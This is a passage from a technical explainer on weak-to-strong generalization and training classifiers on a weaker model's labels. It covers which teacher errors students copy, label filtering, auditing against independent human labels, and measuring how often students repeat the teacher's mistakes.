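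They reduced the copying with a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own answers even where they contradict the teacher's. On the language tasks with the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It lowered the student's agreement with the teacher mainly on items the teacher had got wrong. For large gaps between the models, it also reduced the PGR lost by using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop training, from about 15 points to about 5. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more than with the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

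### Which mistakes students copy

Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though extra capacity can let a student learn more of those errors. Capacity determines only what a student could eventually learn, and when training is limited, what it learns first also matters. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pre-trained models may be hard for larger pre-trained models to fit. They measured the share of the teacher's errors that the student repeated. This *repetition rate* can also be used to test a particular student.

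Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pre-training by training students from hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pre-training. Students from early versions failed to surpass their teachers. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pre-training.

Their theory offers a reason. In a simplified model, the truth depends on a single direction in the data, and the teacher uses a slightly wrong one. A student that starts in a random direction cannot learn the task even from true labels, given the amount of data in the model. If pre-training has already brought the student near the right direction, weak labels can pull it closer. The pull outweighs the teacher's bias as long as

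*r* > *φ*/*μ*,

where *r* is the student's distance from the truth, *φ* limits how far the teacher's errors can distort each training step, and *μ* measures how strongly the task itself pulls the student towards the truth. The student therefore improves at first and then reaches a plateau set by the teacher's bias. For three common choices of the function that links direction to label, the proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees. The theory predicts a plateau, so it does not by itself explain why accuracy fell in some of the OpenAI runs.

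Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers to test how much the type of error matters. In one test, they took a language model's internal representation of science questions, a long list of numbers, and gave the teacher only the first part of the list. The student received the whole list, so it could reproduce the teacher's rule exactly. It was only slightly more accurate than the teacher, and it matched the teacher's labels far more often than those labels were correct. When they instead made equally accurate labels by flipping true labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the labels of a teacher with the shorter list. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

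A similar comparison used full language tasks and always kept the error rate equal to that of a real weak model. When the labels of the longest questions were flipped, students learned the pattern quickly, so training began to reduce their accuracy much earlier. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Results with a real weak model's errors fell between these two, as the student usually improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. Results varied so much at the same error rate that a teacher's error rate alone is a poor guide to how well its students will do.

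In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's opinion, "correct" or "incorrect", and then asked for the student's. Because the teacher's answer was so easy to read off, the students learned to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

This supports the same paper's warning that its experiment may be too optimistic. The students in the experiment had never specifically learned to predict what a small language model would say, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human text. They may therefore imitate a human supervisor's mistakes more easily. The same concern would apply to a student whose pre-training data included a lot of its own teacher's writing.

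### Low agreement is not failure

Low agreement between student and teacher could mean that the student has avoided copying the teacher's mistakes, or that it has learned badly. Stanton and colleagues point out that some of their student image classifiers could outperform the teachers only because distillation partly failed. When the teacher was much stronger, copying it more closely usually helped the student.

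They found that a key reason for the imperfect copying was that training did not fully match the student to the teacher, even on the training examples. Lack of capacity was not the cause, since students with the same architecture as their teachers also fell short, and larger students did hardly any better. They saw the same low agreement between student and teacher in models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, so the problem is not limited to images.

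Agreement also rises with accuracy even when neither model has learned from the other. If three independently trained classifiers are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of items, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second is not a better copy of the third, since neither learned from the other. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, that agreement probably comes from students and teacher being right about the same items. Only if the first teacher's own student agrees with it more often does the comparison indicate that the student has learned something specific to that teacher.

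*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* extended the question to language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. The study measured agreement on final answers and how much of the teacher's wording reappeared in the student's reasoning. Accurate students did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning, but a student that followed the same steps in different words would also score low on word overlap. Still, a student can evidently learn much of what its teacher can do without closely matching the teacher's output.

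### Removing doubtful labels

If wrong labels harm the student, a developer could try to remove them before training. Burns and colleagues trained students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher labelled most confidently. This helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Later studies obtained larger gains with different measures of reliability.

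Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, filtered the teacher's labels by how consistently it answered. They had the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, answer each mathematics problem ten times, took the most frequent answer as the label, and kept the problem only if that answer was frequent enough. A 70-billion-parameter student trained on all the labels scored 75.2% on grade-school problems, a PGR of only 7%. With filtered labels, it scored 80.3%, a PGR of 99%. The 5.1-point gain raised the PGR so much because the teacher and a student trained on true labels scored less than 6 percentage points apart.

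On a harder set of problems, stricter filtering made the students worse past a certain threshold, apparently because they no longer saw enough hard or unusual problems. It lowered the average difficulty, graded from 1 to 5, from 3.48 to 2.66 and cut the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues therefore had the newly trained student answer the discarded problems, kept its consistent answers, and trained the original large model again on the combined set. This raised the grade-school score to 81.5%.

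Filtering labels for consistency works well against a teacher's occasional slips but poorly against its habitual mistakes. If the teacher makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, the wrong label passes the filter. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a calculation can go wrong in many different ways. By contrast, a teacher that takes sarcasm literally would probably do so every time.

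In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network, which they called a trust function, to predict from a teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. A trust function can learn to recognise the teacher's confident mistakes, but only from true labels, since the teacher's labels alone don't indicate which of them are wrong. The true labels can come from outside the target data. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the function on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others.

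In one of their comparisons, the teacher was a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that answered 43.1% of these questions correctly, and the student was the 13-billion-parameter version:

| Training data for the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% |
| Labels about which the teacher was most confident | 75.1% |
| Labels selected by the trust function | 80.9% |
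| True labels | 81.2% |

The table also shows that PGR can exaggerate how much a student learned from its labels. Random teacher labels raised the student's accuracy by only 0.9 points, about 12% of the 7.4-point gain from true labels. Yet the student's PGR, which is measured from the teacher's accuracy of 43.1%, is 83%, mostly because the student was far better than its teacher before it saw any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the student's accuracy before training.

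Across eight combinations of models on these questions, students trained on trusted labels did significantly better than students trained on true labels in one case, showed no statistically significant difference in five, and did worse in two. On chess puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1% with trusted labels from a teacher that solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A student trained on the official solutions reached 39.9%.

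This was partly because the official solutions to the puzzles, used as reference answers, are not always the only good moves. A chess engine often rated a trusted move that counted as "wrong" above the official one. But when Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced all the trusted moves with official solutions, accuracy fell only to 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles. The function tended to select easier puzzles, which explained part of the gain for smaller students but not for the largest. It also became less reliable when they moved it to a different task format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A developer whose task is unlike any labelled data set would therefore still need some true labels for that task.

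### When the data are unevenly mixed

Systematic errors often affect one group of inputs more than others. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land may rely on the background, a shortcut known as a spurious correlation, and then fail on the minority of birds in unusual places. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what happens when such a classifier becomes a teacher.

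In their theory, which covers a regression model, a student with enough data always improves on its teacher if minority examples make up the same share of the teacher's labelled training data and of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student. If the shares differ, the student may not improve even with unlimited data.

In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways. The teacher's error from the correlation then grows with the squared difference between the minority shares in its training data and in the test data. The student's error from the correlation grows with the squared difference between the minority shares in its own training data and in the teacher's. Suppose the test data are balanced, with a minority share of 0.5, while the teacher's data have 0.4 and the student's 0.1. The squared difference is 0.01 for the teacher and 0.09 for the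 student. If the groups are distinct enough, the student's extra error from the correlation outweighs what it gains by filtering out noise.

Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on four image data sets, training only the final classification layer of pre-trained vision models. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. Students of teachers trained on heavily unbalanced data beat those teachers when their own data had the same imbalance. That advantage shrank as the student's data became more balanced, so giving the student more unusual cases does not help much if a biased teacher labels them.

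This would be awkward to apply to labels from a commercial language model, since its customers rarely know what mixture of data it learned from. Liu and colleagues also offer a remedy that does not require identifying the groups. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss function that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased teacher and balanced student data, part of the benefit came from dropping minority examples, where the teacher's labels were least reliable.

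## Scoring the student against independent labels

Filtering or balancing the teacher's labels can make a student more accurate, but a developer cannot measure the student's accuracy from those labels alone. That requires an audit, in which the developer collects independent labels for a sample of items and scores both the teacher and the student against them.

### Running the audit

The first step is to draw items at random from the texts the student will label in use. For a review classifier, these are new reviews from the shop where it will run. If a model helps choose the items, the audit becomes less independent. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. To get enough hostile examples, they used GPT-5.2's labels to select the comments that people would then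 label for training and testing. They acknowledge that their test set therefore depends partly on a model's judgment. Developers can oversample rare cases if they weight each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

Rare classes also determine how large the sample must be. Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 tasks, including one on hostile social-media posts in which every classifier's recall (the share of positive posts it found) was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. Four positive posts among the 1,000 test items would produce this pattern. Such a sample can measure overall accuracy precisely but leave recall almost unknown.

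Next, at least two people label each item independently, using the definition the teacher received and without seeing either model's answer. The wording of the question can greatly affect how well they agree. When Hakimi and colleagues asked pilot annotators for a single overall judgment, agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. In the later rounds, agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale.

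Another person then settles the disputes, also without seeing the teacher's answer. Rechecking only the items on which the human and teacher labels differ raises the teacher's score even if the rechecking is perfect, because it corrects the human errors that count against the teacher but not those that count in its favour. Rechecking a random sample avoids this problem. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 test comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

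The developer must also keep the audited items out of every decision about the models, including the teacher's instructions, the training settings and the choice of checkpoint. Pangakis and Wolken used 2,500 labelled texts per task: 1,000 for training, 250 for improving GPT-4's instructions, 250 for choosing the students' settings and 1,000 for the final test. They estimate that a trained assistant, at 45 seconds per tweet, can label 1,000 tweets in 12.5 hours for about $187. Two labellers would cost twice that, which is still modest for most projects.

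### The completed table

Suppose that the developer of the review classifier audits 1,000 reviews and scores both models on all of them:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 800 | 50 | 850 |
| Teacher wrong | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 920 reviews, the same 92% as before, but the developer now also knows where they disagree. Of the 80 disagreements, 30 fall on the teacher's mistakes. That is more than the 12 expected by chance but fewer than the 40 that the student would need to match its teacher. The student's accuracy is 83%, with a 95% margin of error of

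1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

With 250 reviews the margin would be 4.7 points, and with 4,000 it would be 1.2.

The teacher is 2 points more accurate than the student in this sample. If the developer had tested the two models on separate samples of 1,000 reviews, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.2 points, too wide to rule out chance. Because both models labelled the same reviews, the developer can use a more sensitive comparison, McNemar's test, which counts only the reviews that one model got right and the other got wrong. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), an evaluation of a Yiddish language model, explains that pairing the answers in this way controls for the difficulty of the items.

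If the two models were equally accurate, each of these 80 reviews would be as likely to favour the student as the teacher, like the toss of a fair coin. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation, in which *b* and *c* are the two counts:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|50 − 30| − 1)² / 80 ≈ 4.5

Equally accurate models would produce a value this large only about 3% of the time, so the student is probably a little worse than its teacher. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

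For small counts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 items and breaks one. The probability of a split at least this uneven is 20/512, or about 3.9%, while the approximation gives 4.6%.

McNemar's test cannot detect copying because it excludes the 120 reviews that both models got wrong. A separate calculation uses those reviews to measure how many of its teacher's errors the student repeats.

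### Adding the teacher's labels to a small audit

A developer may have 1,000 audited reviews and 100,000 that only the teacher has labelled. Treating the teacher's labels as true would give an accuracy estimate of 92%, with a margin of error of 0.2 points, that is 9 points too high. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate the estimate from the plentiful but unreliable labels and then use the audited items to correct its bias.

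Let *A* be 1 if the student agrees with the teacher on an item and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if the student's answer is right and 0 if not. With *N* unaudited items and *n* audited ones, the estimate of the student's accuracy is

(mean of *A* over the *N* items) − (mean of *A* − *Y* over the *n* items).

In the running example, this is 0.92 − (0.92 − 0.83) = 0.83, assuming that the unaudited reviews show the same 92% agreement. The estimate is unbiased however poor the teacher's labels are, provided that both sets are random samples from the same source. Its 95% margin is

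1.96 × √(variance of (*A* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *A* / *N*).

When *N* is very large, the second term almost disappears, so the method beats the plain audit only if *A* − *Y* varies less than *Y* does. The variance of *Y* is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.141. The difference *A* − *Y* is zero whenever the teacher is right, +1 on the 120 reviews where the student repeats the teacher's mistake, and −1 on the 30 where it corrects one. Its mean is therefore 0.09 and its variance is 0.15 − 0.09² ≈ 0.142. Because this is slightly more than the variance of *Y*, even unlimited teacher labels would not reduce the margin.

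The reason is that the student repeats its teacher's errors. Of the student's 170 mistakes, 120 match the teacher's labels, so agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to which answers are right. The method would work much better with a very accurate teacher. If the teacher were wrong on only 20 reviews in 1,000, the variance could not exceed 0.02 and the margin would fall below 1 point. But then the developer would have little reason to distrust the teacher's labels.

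The basic method tends to do worse than a plain audit when predictions are inaccurate. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying every *A* in the formula by a weight, *λ*. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the teacher's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.49, which lowers the variance to 0.123 and the margin from 2.3 to 2.2 points. Auditing 150 more reviews would give about the same improvement, and would take one person roughly two hours at 45 seconds per review.

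The same reasoning applies to planning an audit. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predicted labels as true will overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and so collect too few real labels. Its formulas give the number of real labels needed for a given number of predicted ones, and reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative.

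### What studies with human labels have found

Researchers who scored students against human labels have reached quite different conclusions about training on a teacher's labels. Lu and Smith are among the more pessimistic. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on up to 5,000 examples from each of four data sets, using either the data set's own labels or labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, products by category (four in all), manifesto sentences as about the past, present or future, and tweets as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times and counted how many test items received the same answer every time.

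Each cell below gives figures for the data set's own labels, the 3-billion-parameter teacher and the 7-billion-parameter teacher, in that order. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (× 100) | Same answer in all five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 / 93.3 / 93.0 | 93.8 / 93.3 / 92.9 | 90 / 90 / 87 |
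| Products | 96.3 / 66.1 / 92.7 | 96.2 / 66.6 / 92.9 | 95 / 70 / 69 |
| Manifestos | 83.6 / 66.0 / 71.5 | 79.4 / 41.9 / 60.6 | 82 / 50 / 30 |
| Tweets | 91.1 / 86.9 / 83.9 | 75.2 / 65.2 / 56.5 | 89 / 47 / 77 |

On the manifestos and tweets, macro-F1 fell more than accuracy, which points to trouble with the rare classes. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the teacher and its student did badly on them. Students trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. They explain this with the sum described earlier, in which more teacher labels can shrink only the second part, the student's distance from its teacher:

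E[KL(*P* ‖ *P̂*)] ≈ KL(*P* ‖ *P*ₛ) + E[KL(*P*ₛ ‖ *P̂*)]

Here *P* is the true probability of each label, *P*ₛ is the teacher's and *P̂* is the student's, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They also suggest, without proving it, that small differences between training runs do more harm where the teacher is far from the truth, which would explain the unstable answers.

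The audit table shows why the split is only approximate. The teacher is wrong on 15% of reviews and the student disagrees with it on 8%. These add up to 23%, but the student's error rate is 17%. The sum is too high because the student was right on 30 reviews that the teacher got wrong, and each of these is counted in both figures.

The stability figures also warrant some caution. With the smaller teacher, the reported accuracy on manifestos was identical across five runs even though half of the individual answers changed, which is hard to explain unless one of the figures is wrong. The pattern is not uniform either, since tweet classifiers were more stable but less accurate with the larger teacher than with the smaller one.

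Lu and Smith also tried replacing doubtful labels from the larger teacher with the data sets' own labels. Replacing the labels for which the teacher's probabilities were most uncertain slightly lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, which suggests that the teacher was confident about many of the harmful labels. Replacing labels that changed when the teacher saw different examples in its instructions worked better, raising accuracy from 71.5% to 81.6% on manifestos and from 83.9% to 89.2% on tweets.

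Pangakis and Wolken reported much more positive results. Across their 14 tasks, BERT, another small classifier, had a median F1 of 0.62 when trained on 1,000 human labels and 0.59 when GPT-4 had written the labels. GPT-4 itself also scored 0.59. But the pattern of errors differed. Students trained on human labels had a median recall of 0.54 and a median precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) of 0.71. With GPT-4's labels, recall rose to 0.74 and precision fell to 0.50, close to GPT-4's own 0.80 and 0.51.

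The students had apparently taken over their teacher's tendency to answer "yes" too often. Pangakis and Wolken had noticed this tendency while improving the instructions, when GPT-4 at first marked a speech as being about immigration whenever it mentioned a foreign country. In a task on references to political groups, GPT-4's precision was 0.30 and its BERT student's was 0.21, compared with 0.71 for a BERT trained on human labels. The student's F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for the BERT trained on human labels. The median across 14 tasks does not show such failures. Pangakis and Wolken warn that training a classifier on GPT-4's labels would magnify GPT-4's biases, not offset them.

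In the TikTok study, students trained on model labels often did better than those trained on human labels. Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 as teachers, with four kinds of student and ten training runs for each. With 3,800 labels from either source, macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 for GPT-5.2's students and between 0.73 and 0.74 for human-trained students. With about 24,800 labels, GPT-5.2's students scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the human-trained ones for three of the four kinds of student and lower for the fourth. The larger set of model labels cost about $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels.

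These students still made some systematic errors. Both teachers marked comments about border control as hostile more often than humans did, by 49 and 55 percentage points. Their students were also more confident in their errors than human-trained students were. The students gave a probability above 0.9 in 11% to 30% of their errors when GPT-5.2 was the teacher and in 21% to 39% when it was Qwen3.5, compared with 2% to 14% for human-trained students. A moderation team that rechecks only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more errors.

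### Why the results differ

The strength of the teacher probably explains much of the difference. The closest comparison is on the manifestos, since both earlier studies used the same source. Pangakis and Wolken's BERT was only 1 or 2 points less accurate with GPT-4's labels than with human labels, whereas Lu and Smith's students lost 12 to 18 points. The tasks were not identical, since Pangakis and Wolken split the three-way choice into three easier yes-or-no questions. But they also tried a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a labeller on their 14 tasks, and its F1 was 0.16 lower than GPT-4's on average. A larger teacher is not always better, however, as Lu and Smith's larger teacher did worse than the smaller one on tweets.

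The teacher's instructions also affect the student's score. Lu and Smith gave their teachers a short task description and three randomly chosen examples. Pangakis and Wolken revised GPT-4's instructions after comparing its answers with human labels. Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the two questions that their annotators answered. With 3,800 labels, students scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher when GPT-5.2 labelled from both questions than when it labelled from a single question. Hakimi and colleagues also used human labels to decide when to stop training, which can limit how much a student copies. These students therefore benefited from human judgment in ways that a developer without human labels could not reproduce.

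The human training labels differed as well. In the TikTok study, a single crowdworker labelled each training comment, while most test labels came from majority votes. A student trained on model labels can more easily outperform one trained on noisy human labels, especially when there are over six times as many model labels as human ones.

All these comparisons may also favour the student trained on human labels. If its test labels come from the same annotation project, it can learn those annotators' habits, just as a student can learn its teacher's. These habits include systematic errors, which a model-trained student usually cannot learn. Pangakis and Wolken argue that errors in the human labels should matter little when comparing models, because they affect every model equally, but that is reasonable only for random errors. Some of the apparent loss in performance from using a teacher's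 labels may therefore be the human-trained student's advantage in predicting its own labellers. Test labels from a separate group of annotators would help to separate this advantage from any real loss.

### When reviewers see the teacher's answer

People tend to accept plausible suggestions, which psychologists call anchoring, so they may miss mistakes if they are asked to correct the teacher's labels, although this would be cheaper than having them label from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators chose from 20 labels to describe 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama.

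Without suggestions, the annotators' majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. This happened whether or not annotators knew the suggestions came from AI. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones. For a label about trust and relationships in community organisations, it rose from 0.28 to 0.82, although GPT-4's answers had not changed.

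The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided labels, where it appeared 4 times, but it appeared 19 times in the assisted ones. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster, partly because they also had to answer a question about the suggestions' quality.

Suggestions are a problem for an audit even if they improve the labels, because the resulting labels are no longer independent of the model under test. The experiment cannot rule out such an improvement. The unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and a reader can easily overlook one of 20 labels.

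In the running example, suppose that reviewers see the teacher's labels and accept 75 of its 150 mistakes as correct, including 60 of the 120 that the student repeats. The teacher's measured accuracy rises from 85% to 92.5%. The student gains credit for the 60 mistakes it copied and loses credit for 15 reviews it labelled correctly, so copying the teacher's mistakes raises its measured accuracy from 83% to 87.5%.

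Blind labelling has its own drawbacks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) points out that people who work without support get tired, overlook details and change their standards as they go. Dietz proposes that people first write down what a good answer must contain, and that a model then only checks whether each point is present. People still choose the criteria, but the model's checks can be wrong, and the paper presents a prototype without testing its accuracy. For a simple classification task, clearer questions and shorter sessions are safer ways to help labellers.

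### When people disagree

Some items have no single right answer. One TikTok comment combined a tolerant-sounding slogan about taking people as they are with the word *Leitkultur*, a German term for a dominant national culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. It also included an emoji suggesting sarcasm, so the writer may have been mocking either the dominant culture idea or tolerance. Students trained on labels from people, from GPT-5.2 and from Qwen3.5 all chose the reading that the crowd had rejected, with about 0.9 confidence. It would be misleading to count this as an ordinary error.

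A developer can instead give partial credit. Let *qᵢ*(*y*) be the estimated probability that label *y* is right for item *i*, given how people voted. The student's expected accuracy is then the average of *qᵢ*(*h*(*xᵢ*)) over the audited items. If two of three people call a comment hostile, one simple estimate of the probability that it is hostile is 0.6, so a student that answers "hostile" scores 0.6 and one that answers "not hostile" scores 0.4. Hakimi and colleagues tried treating all annotators alike and, separately, estimating how reliable each one was. The main result held both times, with GPT-5.2's students ahead on the same three kinds of classifier. Even a perfect student cannot reach 100% under this scoring, so the developer should also report the highest possible score.

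Another option is to measure how well a further person does on the same task. If someone who did not help to create the audit labels matches them on 90% of reviews, then the student's 83% looks rather better than it does beside 100%. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, used this idea to divide a model's errors into those that come from the task's ambiguity and those specific to the model. They had two graduate students relabel small samples from four educational data sets. If the people's error rate is *H* and the model's is *M*, they attribute to ambiguity the amount

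*HM* / (*H* + *M*),

calculating it separately for near misses and larger errors on a graded scale. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5, the errors attributed to the model fell, while those attributed to the task changed by less than 1%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that better models cannot remove the ambiguity.

The formula itself produces much of this stability. With *H* at 20%, a fall in the model's error rate from 40% to 30% lowers the share attributed to ambiguity only from 13.3% to 12%, whatever caused the improvement. The formula also ignores whether people and the model make mistakes on the same items. A four-cell table with a human labeller in place of the teacher would show this. Ambiguity is a plausible explanation if most of the student's errors fall on items that the human labeller also missed, but not if they fall on items that people find easy.

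## Counting the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats

The audit of 1,000 reviews also provides a simple measure of copying. The *repetition rate* is the probability that the student gives the teacher's label when that label is wrong:

repetition rate = P(*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) | *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*))

In the running example, the teacher mislabelled 150 reviews and the student gave the same wrong label to 120 of them, so the rate is 80%. Random errors by the teacher lower the rate, and systematic errors that the student has learned raise it.

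### Finding enough mistakes

The precision of the rate depends on how many teacher mistakes the audit contains, not on how many reviews. With 150 mistakes, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points.

A more accurate teacher leaves fewer mistakes to count. If the teacher were right on 98% of reviews, the same audit would contain about 20 mistakes and the margin of error would grow to 17.5 points. Finding 150 mistakes would require labelling 7,500 reviews, which would take each labeller about 94 hours at 45 seconds per review.

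Developers can save effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as among reviews where the student and teacher disagree. But if they audited only those reviews, the repetition rate would always be zero, because the student never repeats the teacher's label on them.

Suppose instead that the developer audits 500 disagreements and 500 agreements. In the audit table, the teacher was wrong on 30 of the 80 disagreements and 120 of the 920 agreements. At those rates, the new sample should contain about 188 mistakes that the student did not repeat and 65 that it did. Counting them all equally would give a repetition rate of only 26%. However, the developer can compute from unaudited reviews, at no cost, that disagreements make up 8% of all reviews and agreements 92%. Weighting the two groups by these shares gives

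(0.92 × 65/500) / (0.92 × 65/500 + 0.08 × 188/500) ≈ 0.80.

The margin is now about 4 points for the same amount of labelling.

When the teacher is very accurate, a second labelling model can help flag doubtful reviews. The developer still has to audit some reviews on which the two models agree, because any mistakes the models share are in that group. Each mistake in that group carries a large weight, so a small sample from it can make the whole estimate unstable.

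### Hard reviews

With two classes, each review has only one possible wrong label, so the repetition rate is the student's error rate on the reviews that the teacher got wrong. In the example this is 80%, compared with about 6% on the 850 reviews that the teacher got right. Some reviews mislead almost any model, so this difference is weaker evidence of copying than it looks.

Imagine two models that have never seen each other's labels. A fifth of the reviews are misleading, and each model gets 70% of these wrong, along with 1.25% of the others. Within each group their mistakes are unrelated. Both models are 85% accurate, and the share of the first model's mistakes that the second also makes is

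(0.2 × 0.7² + 0.8 × 0.0125²) / 0.15 ≈ 65%.

Real models also tend to fail on the same items. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that pairs of models tended to answer the same multiple-choice questions correctly, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.52. It roughly measures a question's difficulty by the share of other models that answer it correctly. A developer could group reviews by such a score to compare ones of similar difficulty, but with three other models the score has only four possible values, so difficulty would still vary a lot within each group.

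Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found even closer agreement on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. They could not identify the cause, which may be similar training text, misleading questions, or mistakes in the answer key. They flagged possible errors in 5.5% of the answers, too few to explain most of the correlation.

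Wrong audit labels also raise the repetition rate. If both models label a review correctly and the audit label is wrong, the review counts as a teacher mistake that the student repeated. If 20 of the 120 repeated mistakes were of this kind, the true rate would be 77% (100 out of 130) rather than 80% (120 out of 150).

### The same wrong answer

When a task has more than two classes, the developer can check whether the student chose the same wrong label as the teacher. For example, if the teacher labels a complaint "neutral" when the correct label is "negative", a student that answers "mixed" is also wrong but has not repeated the teacher's mistake. Counting only exact matches makes the repetition rate more informative, although models that have not learned from each other often choose the same wrong label too.

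*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered more than 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared characteristics.

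The random baseline is too easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models may favour particular positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a stricter baseline that kept each model's overall preference for options A, B, C and D. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions they both missed, compared with a baseline of 27% to 38%. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and the difference was not statistically significant for the largest Claude model. Some of the answer keys may also have been wrong. Even the stricter baseline does not account for a wrong option that is especially tempting on a particular question.

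The pattern extends to forecasts. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors, measured as the forecast probability minus the outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from other research. Some correlation is unavoidable with this measure because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

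A student could therefore repeat more than half of its teacher's mistakes without having copied any of them. To tell how many it copied, the developer needs to know how many of the same mistakes a similar student would have made without learning from that teacher.

### A control student

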